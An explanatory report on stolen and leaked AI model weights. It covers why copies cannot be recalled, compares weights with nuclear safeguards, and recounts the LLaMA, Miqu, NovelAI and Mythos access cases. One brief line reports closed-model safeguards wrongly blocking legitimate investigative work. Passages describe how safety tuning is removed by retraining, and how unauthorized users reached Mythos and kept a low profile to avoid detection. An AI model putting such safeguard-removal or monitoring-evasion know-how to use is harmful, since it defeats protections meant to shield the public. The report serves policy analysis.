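# Stolen and Leaked AI Model Weights: Copying, Recall and the Comparison with Nuclear Weapons

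## What model weights are, and what nuclear controls rely on

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learned in training. They are stored in a computer file, and with the right software and chips they are enough to run the model. A thief who copies the file leaves the company that made the model with its own copy. The thief can then make as many more copies as there is disk space for, and nobody can be sure of ever collecting them all. Economists call such a good non-rival, meaning that one party can hold it without depriving another of it. Stealing a nuclear warhead, by contrast, gives the thief only one warhead and leaves the state that owned it with one fewer.

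Writers on AI policy often compare AI with nuclear weapons, usually because they fear harm on a similar scale. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, likens the two for their irreversible risks and potential for catastrophe, but sees the key difference in how fast they spread. That difference matters to anyone who wants to control AI with the methods governments have developed over decades for nuclear weapons. Whether those methods would work depends on which properties of nuclear weapons they rely on, and whether a file of model weights shares them.

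### Weights, training and inference

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how much one unit affects the next. The weights are learned in training rather than written by hand. The developer runs the model on examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. In a model that handles images, the first layers may end up detecting edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers may combine these into faces or objects. This account follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the research on advanced AI with guidance from more than 100 experts.

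Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the result, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, which needs less computing power but much more human labour. Both stages change the weights, so the finished file contains the results of both.

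Inference is the use of a trained model. For example, when someone asks an AI system to plan a trip, the model uses what it learned about geography, transport and food to write an itinerary. Inference does not use up or degrade the weights, so the same file can serve millions of requests, whereas a warhead can be used only once.

Most people who use a leading model never come near its weights. They type a question, the text travels to a data centre, the model runs there and the answer comes back. A model that its developer offers only in this way, or through a programming interface for other companies' software, is a closed model; Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 are examples. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, anyone may download the file and run it on their own computers or on rented ones. (Open-weight is a broader term than open source, because most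 developers who publish weights keep back the training data and the training code.)

The provider of a closed model can monitor how customers use it, cut off those who abuse it, and fix a flaw for everyone at once. A developer who has published the weights can release a fixed version but cannot make anyone install it, and malicious users can remove the model's safeguards with a little more training. Bengio and colleagues expect stolen closed weights to pose much the same risks as published ones, possibly without any of the precautions a developer can take before a planned release. They also find that closed models are more capable on average, which makes them worth stealing.

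Theft means that an intruder or an insider takes the weights, a leak means that someone with legitimate access passes them on, and a release means that the owner publishes them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, while the American research organisation RAND (2024) counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, Meta's LLaMA in 2023. The absence of confirmed thefts is weaker evidence than it may seem, because copying leaves the owner's file in place and a victim who notices may prefer to keep quiet.

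### The cost of making weights and the cost of copying them

Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, including data and specialised labour as well as computing power. RAND gives older figures for training alone of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also puts the computing used for GPT-4 at thousands of GPU-years. A GPU-year is the work one specialised chip does in a year.

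RAND chose to concentrate on weights, out of everything an AI company might want to protect, because they combine all the things that are difficult to get: computing power, training data, and the improvements in method that the company's researchers have found. A rival needs all of these to produce the weights itself, but none of them to copy the file. To use the copy, it still needs chips to run the model on, and it has to know or work out the model's architecture, the layout of the network into which the numbers fit. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights. It is much less information, many employees have to know it, and an engineer can memorize it.

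Copying costs next to nothing by comparison, and a worked example gives the scale. Take a model with a trillion weights and suppose that each one occupies a single byte of storage. The file is then a trillion bytes long, or one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A byte is eight bits, so the file comes to 8 trillion bits, and a network link that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second needs

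8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds,

or a little over 13 minutes. If the developer stores each weight in two bytes, which is also common, both the size and the time double. The order of magnitude is realistic: RAND cites an outside estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes, and expected leading models to grow substantially from there.

The 13 minutes covers only the raw transfer, on an unobstructed link that carries nothing else. A theft takes longer because an intruder first has to get into the network, find the file and gain the right to read it, and may then send it out slowly to blend in with ordinary traffic. At a hundredth of the speed, the same terabyte takes about 22 hours. Size therefore helps the defender somewhat, and RAND counts it as an advantage because large files make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. That advantage lasts only until the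 thief has a full copy on a machine they control, where they can make more copies in minutes that the defender cannot monitor.

Making model weights costs far more than copying them on any plausible assumption. If making them cost $200 million, at the low end of "hundreds of millions", and storing and sending a copy cost as much as $1,000, making them would still be 200,000 times as expensive. The tenth copy would also cost as little as the second, which is the sharpest contrast with nuclear weapons. A state that has built one bomb can build the next more easily because it already has the design and the factories, but it needs more fissile material for each bomb.

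### What nuclear controls rely on

Fissile material here means the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that a nuclear weapon needs for its explosive chain reaction. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that a bomb requires, so a state has to raise that share in an enrichment plant, to around 90 per cent for a typical weapon. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a reactor has to produce it and a chemical plant then has to separate it from the spent fuel. Makrehchi contrasts fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once somebody releases the weights.

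Building a nuclear bomb requires information, some of which has leaked, but even a state with a perfect design cannot build a bomb without fissile material. Controls therefore concentrate on the material, which has several properties that make it easier to control. It is scarce and hard to make, so it can come from only a limited number of places. It is also physical, so it has a weight and a location, and anyone who takes it from one building has to store it in another. It can be detected because it emits radiation, the plants that produce it are large, and handling it leaves traces that a laboratory can find.

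The main legal instrument is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It aims to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, promote disarmament and encourage cooperation in peaceful nuclear energy, and almost all states have signed it, with Israel, India and Pakistan among the exceptions, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The treaty recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states. Article III requires every other member to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to a tutorial by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the agency uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

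The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* gives the formal objective of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", along with deterrence through the risk of early detection. A significant quantity is roughly the amount that a first bomb might take. The IAEA tries to detect diversion soon enough for other governments to act, but it does not guard the material and could not stop a government that was set on taking it. This approach works only because a state that has diverted material still needs time to turn it into a weapon.

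In practice, inspectors mostly monitor physical objects. They compare a state's declared stock with what they find, put seals on containers that show whether anyone has opened them, and leave cameras running between visits. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states, verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. Most of these techniques depend on the controlled item being a physical object, so they would not work on a file. A seal on a server rack can show whether anyone has removed a disk, but someone could still read the disk without breaking the seal.

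Nuclear controls have serious gaps, which a fair comparison with AI has to include. In the five nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA applies safeguards only at selected facilities, under voluntary agreements. Elsewhere, its confidence depends on how much access a government allows. An Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved as a model in 1997, lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and follow up inconsistencies in a state's declarations. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, the IAEA says it can give credible assurances only where such a protocol is in force alongside the basic safeguards agreement. Political cooperation has also worsened. In May 2026, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) failed for the third time running to agree on the outcome of a review conference. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes this to a deadlock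 over Iran.

Iran is also the clearest current example of inspectors losing track of material. The IAEA (2025) stopped its verification work there in June 2025, when Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites. It estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent before the conflict. Kelly (2026) reported in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* that, a year later, Iran had still not told the agency how much of its enriched uranium had survived or where it was. This is a bad failure, but inspectors still know what they are looking for and how much of it there was. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said that their first goal on returning would be to check whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing. Accounting for every kilogram would settle the question about that stock. A similar check could not rule out the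 theft of model weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

The same property lets outsiders estimate the number of warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the world total at 12,241 in January 2025, with about 90 per cent in American and Russian hands. Information that governments keep secret could change that estimate, but there is a definite number of warheads to estimate. There is no comparable total for a popular open-weight model, because a count of downloads would miss every copy people have since made from them and would soon be out of date.

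Training a leading model resembles making fissile material in that it takes a great deal of money and specialised equipment that few organisations have. Once training ends, however, anyone with access to the weights can copy them in minutes, while fissile material stays about as hard to obtain as it was to make.

That difference affects three aims of nuclear policy: stopping weapons from spreading, verifying their destruction and keeping a lead over rivals. Safeguards help stop the spread of weapons by accounting for a scarce material, but it is not obvious what anyone would account for when the item is a file. States that give up weapons need to verify their destruction, but a developer that deletes a model in front of inspectors has shown only that one copy is gone. A government or company may spend heavily to stay ahead in AI, yet a rival might acquire the model in an afternoon. How much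 the lead is then worth depends on what the rival can do with the copy.

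## What it means that weights can be copied and cannot be recalled

The statement that anyone can copy stolen weights and nobody can recall them combines four claims: copying leaves the original in place, each further copy costs almost nothing, the owner may never notice the theft, and nobody can show afterwards that every copy is gone. Some of this is true of any computer file, and some of it depends on how well the owner keeps watch, who took the file and what they did with it next. Better security can change only the parts that depend on those circumstances.

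### Four claims in one phrase

Weights are data, so copying them leaves the original in place. An owner can make the file harder to read, but no security measure can change the fact that one party can use a copy without depriving another of theirs.

Because weights are data, anyone with a readable copy can make more with little money or effort, but obtaining the first may take a great deal of both. An intelligence service might spend years trying to break into a company's network and still get nothing. A defender who wants to make theft harder has to do it before the first readable copy gets out.

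The owner of stolen weights still has the original copy, so the theft may go unnoticed. But sending a terabyte across a network leaves records if somebody has set up a system to keep them, and a company that checks those records, or limits how much data can leave, has a fair chance of catching the transfer. A thief may also reveal the theft later by using the model carelessly or boasting about it. Some thefts may well never be discovered, depending on the owner and the thief.

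An owner can rarely prove that a model has been recalled. Recalling a model means getting back or destroying every copy, so that no unauthorised holder keeps the capability. To prove this, the owner would need a complete account of every machine the file had been on and everyone who could have read it there. Such an account might exist if the file spent an hour on one closely monitored server, but it becomes less believable with every transfer. A recall can still happen without proof. If a thief panics and wipes the only drive holding the stolen file, the model has been recalled, though the owner has no way of knowing. "Cannot be recalled" is therefore too strong as a general rule.

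### Using a model without holding it

All of this applies to people who have the weights file. Unauthorized access to a hosted model is much weaker than having the file, and press reports often confuse the two.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies early access to Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding software flaws for a general release. Members of a private online chat group interested in unreleased AI models also gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the programme, according to ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026). Almost everything known about the case comes from a single Bloomberg investigation, which other outlets relayed. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* recounts that the group came in through Anthropic's computer system for outside vendors, and that one member had access through a job at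 a contractor. The group then guessed the model's online location from what they knew of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had learned by breaking into Mercor, an AI training start-up.

That last detail appears in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). On all of these accounts, the users sent requests to a model running on computers they did not control and got answers back. No weights leaked, although the article's headline calls the episode a leak. Anthropic said it had found no breach beyond the vendor environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

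The group's members stuck to simple tasks such as building websites so that Anthropic would not notice them and cut off their access, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. If they had held a copy of the weights, they might still have feared the police, but they would have had no reason to worry about losing the model.

An owner can only cut off users it knows about, however. Bloomberg published its report two weeks after the group got in, and Quiroz-Gutierrez relays that the users still had access at that point. Anthropic's statement spoke of investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests, though it does not prove, that the company learned of the problem from outside. Cutting off access also does nothing about the answers people already have. Had the group asked Mythos for ways to break into a bank,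 closing the account would not have removed the instructions from their computers. (A rival can also use a large collection of answers to train a model of its own, a technique known as distillation.)

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum had got into Mythos, China already had too. He may be right, but he inferred this from how easy the access was and offered no evidence of Chinese access. Even if he is right, Chinese users of a hosted Mythos would have needed a connection that Anthropic could close, which they would not need to run their own copy of the weights.

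Two months later, an American government order showed that such a closure can be complete. The export control order, which Anthropic received on 12 June 2026, required it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company objected to "recalling a commercial model" that hundreds of millions of people could use over what it regarded as a minor flaw in the safeguards. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had restored worldwide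 access to Fable 5 by 1 July.

Whatever its merits, the order worked at once, and Anthropic could later reverse its effects, because customers had only ever used the model over a connection. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order could have stopped it from distributing more copies, but customers who had already downloaded them could have kept using them.

### What the holder of a copy gains

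A thief who has the weights and the chips to run them escapes several of the provider's controls, including monitoring. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards, and it watches for successful attacks so it can shut them down. It would get no such data from a model running on the thief's own machines.

Someone who runs a copied model on their own computer also has no account that the developer can close. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic could not have done any of this if those people had been running Claude on their own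 computers.

The holder also decides whether to accept updates, and can keep a version with a useful flaw indefinitely. But a stolen model misses the provider's improvements, so it falls behind the owner's newest one unless the thief can develop it further. The holder can also examine the model at leisure, and Bengio and colleagues warn that malicious actors may be able to use weights they hold to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

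Honest users value the same independence. When AI agents from OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, Hugging Face's investigators found that the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified their work as an attack and blocked it. They used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports. A provider's control over a hosted model will sometimes stop legitimate users, which is partly why many companies want open weights to remain legal.

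Finally, the holder can remove the safeguards. Many providers use separate filters to check a model's inputs and outputs. These filters aren't part of the weights, so a thief who takes only the weights can run the model without them. Other safeguards are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. The thief has to change the weights to remove those.

### How long trained safeguards last

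Recent tests suggest that removing the safeguards from open-weight models is not hard. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences against tampering. They scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one of the attacks.

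The researchers counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This makes the finding more worrying, because a model that complies with every request but has lost its abilities is not much use to a criminal. Without this condition, some models looked even more harmful, but they may no longer have been able to give practical help.

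Developers have often overestimated their defences against hostile retraining. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that earlier papers commonly claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, while outside testers put the best defences at several hundred. The 21 models were small, with at most 8 billion weights, so applying the result to a stolen frontier model requires some extrapolation. The result does fit what people already do to published models. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face under a search term for models altered to remove their refusals.

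The best counter-evidence concerns a different safeguard, which is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, rather than teach the model to refuse dangerous questions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with material related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens (fragments of text), and were the most resistant in all but one comparison. Retraining on harmless text did not restore the missing knowledge either. Bengio and colleagues put the advantage of filtering over defences added after training at about ten times, but note that it may also remove some useful abilities.

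This gain would survive a theft, since a thief cannot extract knowledge that the file does not contain. But the measure has to be in place before training, and it suits some dangers better than others. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant. It is much harder to see how a developer could leave out the ability to find software flaws and still sell Mythos, because companies wanted it for that purpose. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted. A stolen copy of such a model will probably contain the abilities that its owner most wanted to restrict.

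### Four cases

A useful definition of weights that can be copied and cannot be recalled has to count only copies that someone can read. If a thief steals an encrypted copy without the key, the original is still in place, the thief can duplicate the file at almost no cost, the owner may not have noticed, and nobody can count the duplicates, but the thief cannot run the model.

Encryption makes a kind of recall possible. If the owner destroys every copy of the key, every encrypted copy of the weights becomes useless, wherever it is. But the key can be copied too. Weights are awkward to smuggle out because the files are so large, whereas a typical key is 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a slip of paper. The owner also has to decrypt the weights somewhere to run the model, which gives an intruder another place to look for them. And a thief can store the encrypted file for years in case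 they later get the key.

The clearest case in which stolen weights can be recalled is when police arrest the thief before the file is passed on and seize the only drive holding it. It is hard to know that no other copy exists. Investigators can check network records, search the thief's devices and online accounts, and offer a lighter sentence in return for any hidden copies. An arrest within an hour of the theft would leave few possibilities to rule out, but the same evidence would be less convincing after a month, because a terabyte can be copied in minutes. The owner may become confident enough to act, but cannot prove that every copy has been recovered.

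A state that steals a model and guards it presents nearly the opposite problem. The owner may know who has the weights and still be unable to get them back, since no police force can search another government's data centres. Yet the model may spread no further. The state has good reasons to keep it secret, because sharing it would give the state's own rivals the same advantage, might arm criminals or terrorists at home, and would expose the theft. There is then one more holder, much as there would be if one more country built a bomb. The owner's government can threaten that holder, bargain with it or try to sabotage its computers. It might even persuade the state to delete the model, although checking that the deletion was complete would be harder.

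When somebody posts the file publicly, the owner can ask websites to take it down, as Meta did after its LLaMA model leaked in 2023. Bengio and colleagues describe removal from the main hosting sites as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Removal does not affect the copies held by people who have already saved the file or posted it elsewhere, and these people are likely to include the most determined. No one has a list of them, so no one can arrest them all or negotiate with them.

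### A secret thief and a public leak

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the number of holders. Suppose that investigators look into each one and become 95 per cent confident that this holder has deleted every copy. If the holders act independently, the chance that all *n* of them have done so is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times:

one holder: 0.95, or 95 per cent;

ten holders: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60 per cent;

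a hundred holders: 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or less than 1 per cent.

The 95 per cent figure is only an illustration, and would be too high for a hostile state. Even with evidence this good about each holder, confidence in a full recall falls sharply as the number of holders, *n*, grows. After a public leak, investigators could not calculate it, because they would not know *n*.

Theft by one state and a public leak are therefore different kinds of spread, even if both begin with the same intrusion. The owner is also more likely to find out about a leak, because it is public. Companies and governments can then assume that criminals have the model and start repairing whatever it might be used to attack. A state that keeps its copy secret gives no such warning, so the owner may believe for years that it alone has the model. The victim may therefore be less prepared for this kind of theft than for a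 leak, even though the model spreads less.

How hard a theft is to reverse depends on who holds readable copies and whether they share them, and both can change. A state that has stolen a model has to protect it from its own employees and from other countries' spies, and it may do this worse than the company it robbed. Intelligence agencies have lost control of secret hacking tools in this way. A single upload can turn a secret theft into a public leak, and after that even the thief cannot make the model secret again.

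## The LLaMA leak of 2023 and other known losses of weights

The best-documented public leak of model weights began as a controlled release. On 24 February 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook, announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Anyone could read the paper and use the code for running the models, but Meta gave the weights only to people it had approved. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would grant access case by case to academic researchers and to people in government, civil society and industry laboratories. The licence allowed research but not commercial use.

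Meta argued that few researchers had the computers to train or run large models, so outsiders could hardly study the models' faults. It had therefore made LLaMA small and trained it for longer than usual. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that the version with 13 billion weights beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most benchmarks and could run on a single GPU. It also reports that the largest version was competitive with the best models of the time. The small size was meant to help researchers, but it also made the leaked copy easier to run for everyone who downloaded it.

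### From release to leak in a week

On Friday 3 March a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a torrent of the weights, though Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) puts the post on Thursday evening, Indian time. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another instead of from a central server. The file stays available as long as the people connected have all the pieces between them, and no single company can remove it.

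Meta would not discuss where the leak came from, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, but it acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who compared the leaked files with the official ones, told the outlet that they matched.

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, published his own account of what happened next. He had started on the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. Among the first files to arrive he found the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. The link still worked, and delivered the weights straight from Meta at 220 megabytes per second. If each weight takes up two bytes, the four models come to about 236 gigabytes, or 236,000 megabytes, and downloading all of them at that speed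 takes

236,000 ÷ 220 ≈ 1,070 seconds,

or about 18 minutes. This fits Presser's recollection that he was experimenting with LLaMA within half an hour.

Presser told his followers about the link. It led to a server that Meta controlled, so Meta was able to close it within two hours. It was about two in the morning, and Presser left a party to set up a replacement. Ninety minutes later he had a full copy on a storage service run by the internet company Cloudflare, and his download script fetched the weights from there. Distributing such large files would normally have cost him thousands of dollars in transfer fees, but this service charged none. He assumed that thousands of people got LLaMA this way, although he had no count.

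CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's official LLaMA repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* interpreted the proposal as mockery of the application process. The next day, another user proposed adding links to copies on Hugging Face.

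Presser thought the leaker was an approved applicant, and that Meta could identify the person because it had probably generated a separate download link for each applicant. If so, Meta could have punished the leaker and perhaps deterred others, but punishment would not have recovered any copies.

The LLaMA leak is poor evidence on whether a company can keep weights secret, because Meta had sent complete files to outsiders who kept them on their own machines. Suppose Meta had approved 1,000 people, and each independently had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the files. The chance of at least one leak would then have been 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

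### What the takedowns achieved

Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face on 6 March. A Hugging Face employee, osanseviero, posted one of them publicly in *Legal issue(s)* and asked Meta and the uploader to respond in the open. Hugging Face complied with the requests. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, also warned users against uploading the weights, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

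On 20 March Meta (2023), through a contractor, sent GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, Presser's download script. Meta claimed that the script's repository infringed its copyright, and that so did all or most of the repository's forks, which are copies that other users make in their own accounts. The sender had reviewed only a sample of the forks, but GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network because there were more than 100.

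llama-dl was a program for downloading the LLaMA weights from somewhere else. Removing it made the weights harder to find for people who did not know where to look, but it did not delete the copies already on people's computers. By then, people had been sharing the weights by torrent for 17 days.

GitHub had good reason to comply without asking whether Meta was right. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law, a website is not liable for infringing material its users upload if it follows a set procedure, as GitHub explains in its takedown policy. The copyright owner sends a notice and the site removes the material. A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice to have the material restored. No court has to review the claim unless the two sides take the dispute further.

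It is doubtful that copyright covers model weights. Copyright protects original works by human authors, but a training algorithm set LLaMA's weights, using text that other people had written. Meta could argue that its engineers made creative choices in selecting the data and designing the training, but it is not obvious that those choices give the company rights in the weights. Meta's position was also a little awkward. A Business Insider report, relayed by Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, contrasted the company's use of copyright to protect Llama with its arguments against the same law in other cases.

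Meta had few better options, however. Its licence bound only the researchers who had accepted it, while copyright, if it applies to the weights, also binds strangers who downloaded the torrent.

Even an undisputed copyright would not have solved most of the problem. Takedowns work on websites that the copyright owner can identify and that want to obey the law, but a torrent has no such host. Anthropic had the same difficulty in 2026, when a packaging error exposed 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) records the incident, and The Decoder reported that users cloned the code more than 8,000 times on GitHub despite mass takedowns. Source code is much smaller than a file of weights and so easier to share, but LLaMA spread despite its size.

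### What people built, and whether they needed the leak

Within weeks people were running and modifying LLaMA far outside the group that Meta had approved. The leak cannot be credited with all of this work, because some of it came from people who had, or could have had, a copy from Meta.

On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, software for running the LLaMA models on ordinary computers. Users have to supply the weights themselves. An approved researcher could have written the same program and used it with an authorised copy, but without the leak, only people Meta had approved would have had weights to run.

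Users can run a model in less memory by quantising it, which means storing each weight less precisely in fewer bits. Hardware had looked like the main obstacle to using LLaMA. Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own the equipment to run the largest version. At two bytes per weight, its 65 billion weights need 130 gigabytes of memory, more than a single leading chip had at the time. At one byte per weight they need 65 gigabytes, and at half a byte the version with 13 billion weights needs only 6.5. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes one user who ran the largest model on a single Nvidia A100 chip. The programmer Simon Willison got the version with 13 billion weights working on a MacBook.

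Alpaca was a version of the smallest LLaMA that researchers at Stanford University had trained to follow instructions. Meta had invited academics to apply for access, so the project did not depend on a leak. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, the researchers withheld the retrained weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. Anyone else who wanted to use their method needed the original weights, which people without Meta's approval could get from the torrent.

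Vicuna was another retrained LLaMA that an approved researcher could have made. By 19 April, less than seven weeks after the leak, developers had already combined Vicuna with a model for handling images to make LLaVA (Willison, 2023). Such derivatives make a recall even harder. Each keeps much of what the original learned, but a search for exact copies would miss it because its weights no longer match the original file. Researchers are working on ways to tell which model another descends from. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a thorough map of the open-weight models would take large-scale projects.

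In one early case of misuse, users got a chatbot on the messaging platform Discord to produce hate speech. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, had built it from the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, which he said he had downloaded legitimately. If so, Meta's approval process would not have prevented the misuse even without the leak.

### Warnings, harms and an open successor

Some observers expected much worse. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position, because its model was still fairly closed to the public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried more generally that since nobody fully knew what these models could do, each one that spread widely gave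 someone another chance to discover a dangerous ability in it.

The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan were more sceptical. They wrote that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time, but there did not seem to be any documented cases. They did not count students who cheat or websites full of AI-written filler, since the people responsible do not intend harm. Late in 2023, a Stanford policy brief still called the evidence of added risk from open weights "quite limited", according to VentureBeat.

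No catastrophe followed the LLaMA leak, which is good evidence about the risk of leaking similarly capable models but weak evidence about stronger ones. LLaMA was released without the further training that makes a chatbot answer questions properly, and it was far worse at finding software flaws than Mythos, which Anthropic restricted three years later because of that skill. Smaller harms may also have gone unrecorded, because a phishing email does not show which model wrote it.

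In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta about the leak and asked how the company had assessed the risks before releasing the model. Meta had already told reporters that it would keep sharing its research (Guzman, 2023, *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate*). On 18 July it released Llama 2 with open weights, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, under a licence that permitted many commercial uses.

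Four and a half months after the leak, people who had never qualified for the original LLaMA could get a newer model, Llama 2, from Meta itself. This makes the leak's lasting effects hard to measure, since people could have used Llama 2 for much of what they later did with LLaMA. It also limits what the case can show about stolen models in general, because an owner who plans to publish a successor within months loses much less from a leak than one whose business or security depends on keeping the weights private. Meta did not intend to publish everything, and VentureBeat reported that it had promised to restrict its unreleased frontier weights to staff who needed them for their jobs.

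Biderman, who did not oppose open research, thought the leak would make companies less willing to share models with academics. Meta's next release did not fit this prediction, but most other large developers continued to offer their models only through chatbots and programming interfaces.

### The Mistral and NovelAI cases

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users soon suspected that it came from Mistral, a French AI company. The Decoder reported that in users' early tests, the model matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, on most tasks. On one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4.

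Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak within days. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", according to VentureBeat, and described the model as an old one that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 and distributed "quite openly". Mensch had an interest in playing down the loss, but his account is consistent with the model's good test results, because an old model can still be better than anything else people are free to download.

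The leaked copy was quantised and carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help an owner recognise a model or trace a particular copy to find where a leak began. A watermark does not stop anyone from running the model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes making watermarks survive changes to the model as an unsolved problem. Mensch suggested in a comment on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", but he did not demand a takedown. He may have judged that removal would achieve little, or that the attention was good for business.

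An earlier case looks more like theft by an intruder. NovelAI, a service for writing stories and making images with AI, suffered a data breach on 6 October 2022 in which its source code leaked. The intruder probably also got the weights of at least one model, because Anlatan, the company behind NovelAI, complained in a takedown notice to GitHub that a user was distributing "our model and development code" for the second time.

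### Leaks, thefts and the public record

In 2024 RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, "and arguably two", citing reports on LLaMA and Mistral. RAND probably hedged on the Mistral model because it was old and Mensch claimed that Mistral had distributed it freely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

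These statements are compatible because they refer to different events. Meta had apparently sent LLaMA to the person who leaked it, and Mistral had given its model to the employer of the person who leaked that one, so neither leak required a break-in. The *International AI Safety Report* treats theft and leakage as two separate ways closed weights can get out, and its statement about the record covers only theft.

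The NovelAI case is harder to reconcile with "no confirmed theft". If the intruder did take a model, then a theft of weights had happened three years before the date in the report, and the owner had complained in public about the copies. A takedown notice may not have been firm enough confirmation for the report. The passage may also refer only to leading models, since it discusses closed models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. RAND's count more clearly excludes NovelAI, because it covers only models that were among the most capable of their time. "No confirmed theft" is therefore a safer statement about frontier models than about AI models in general.

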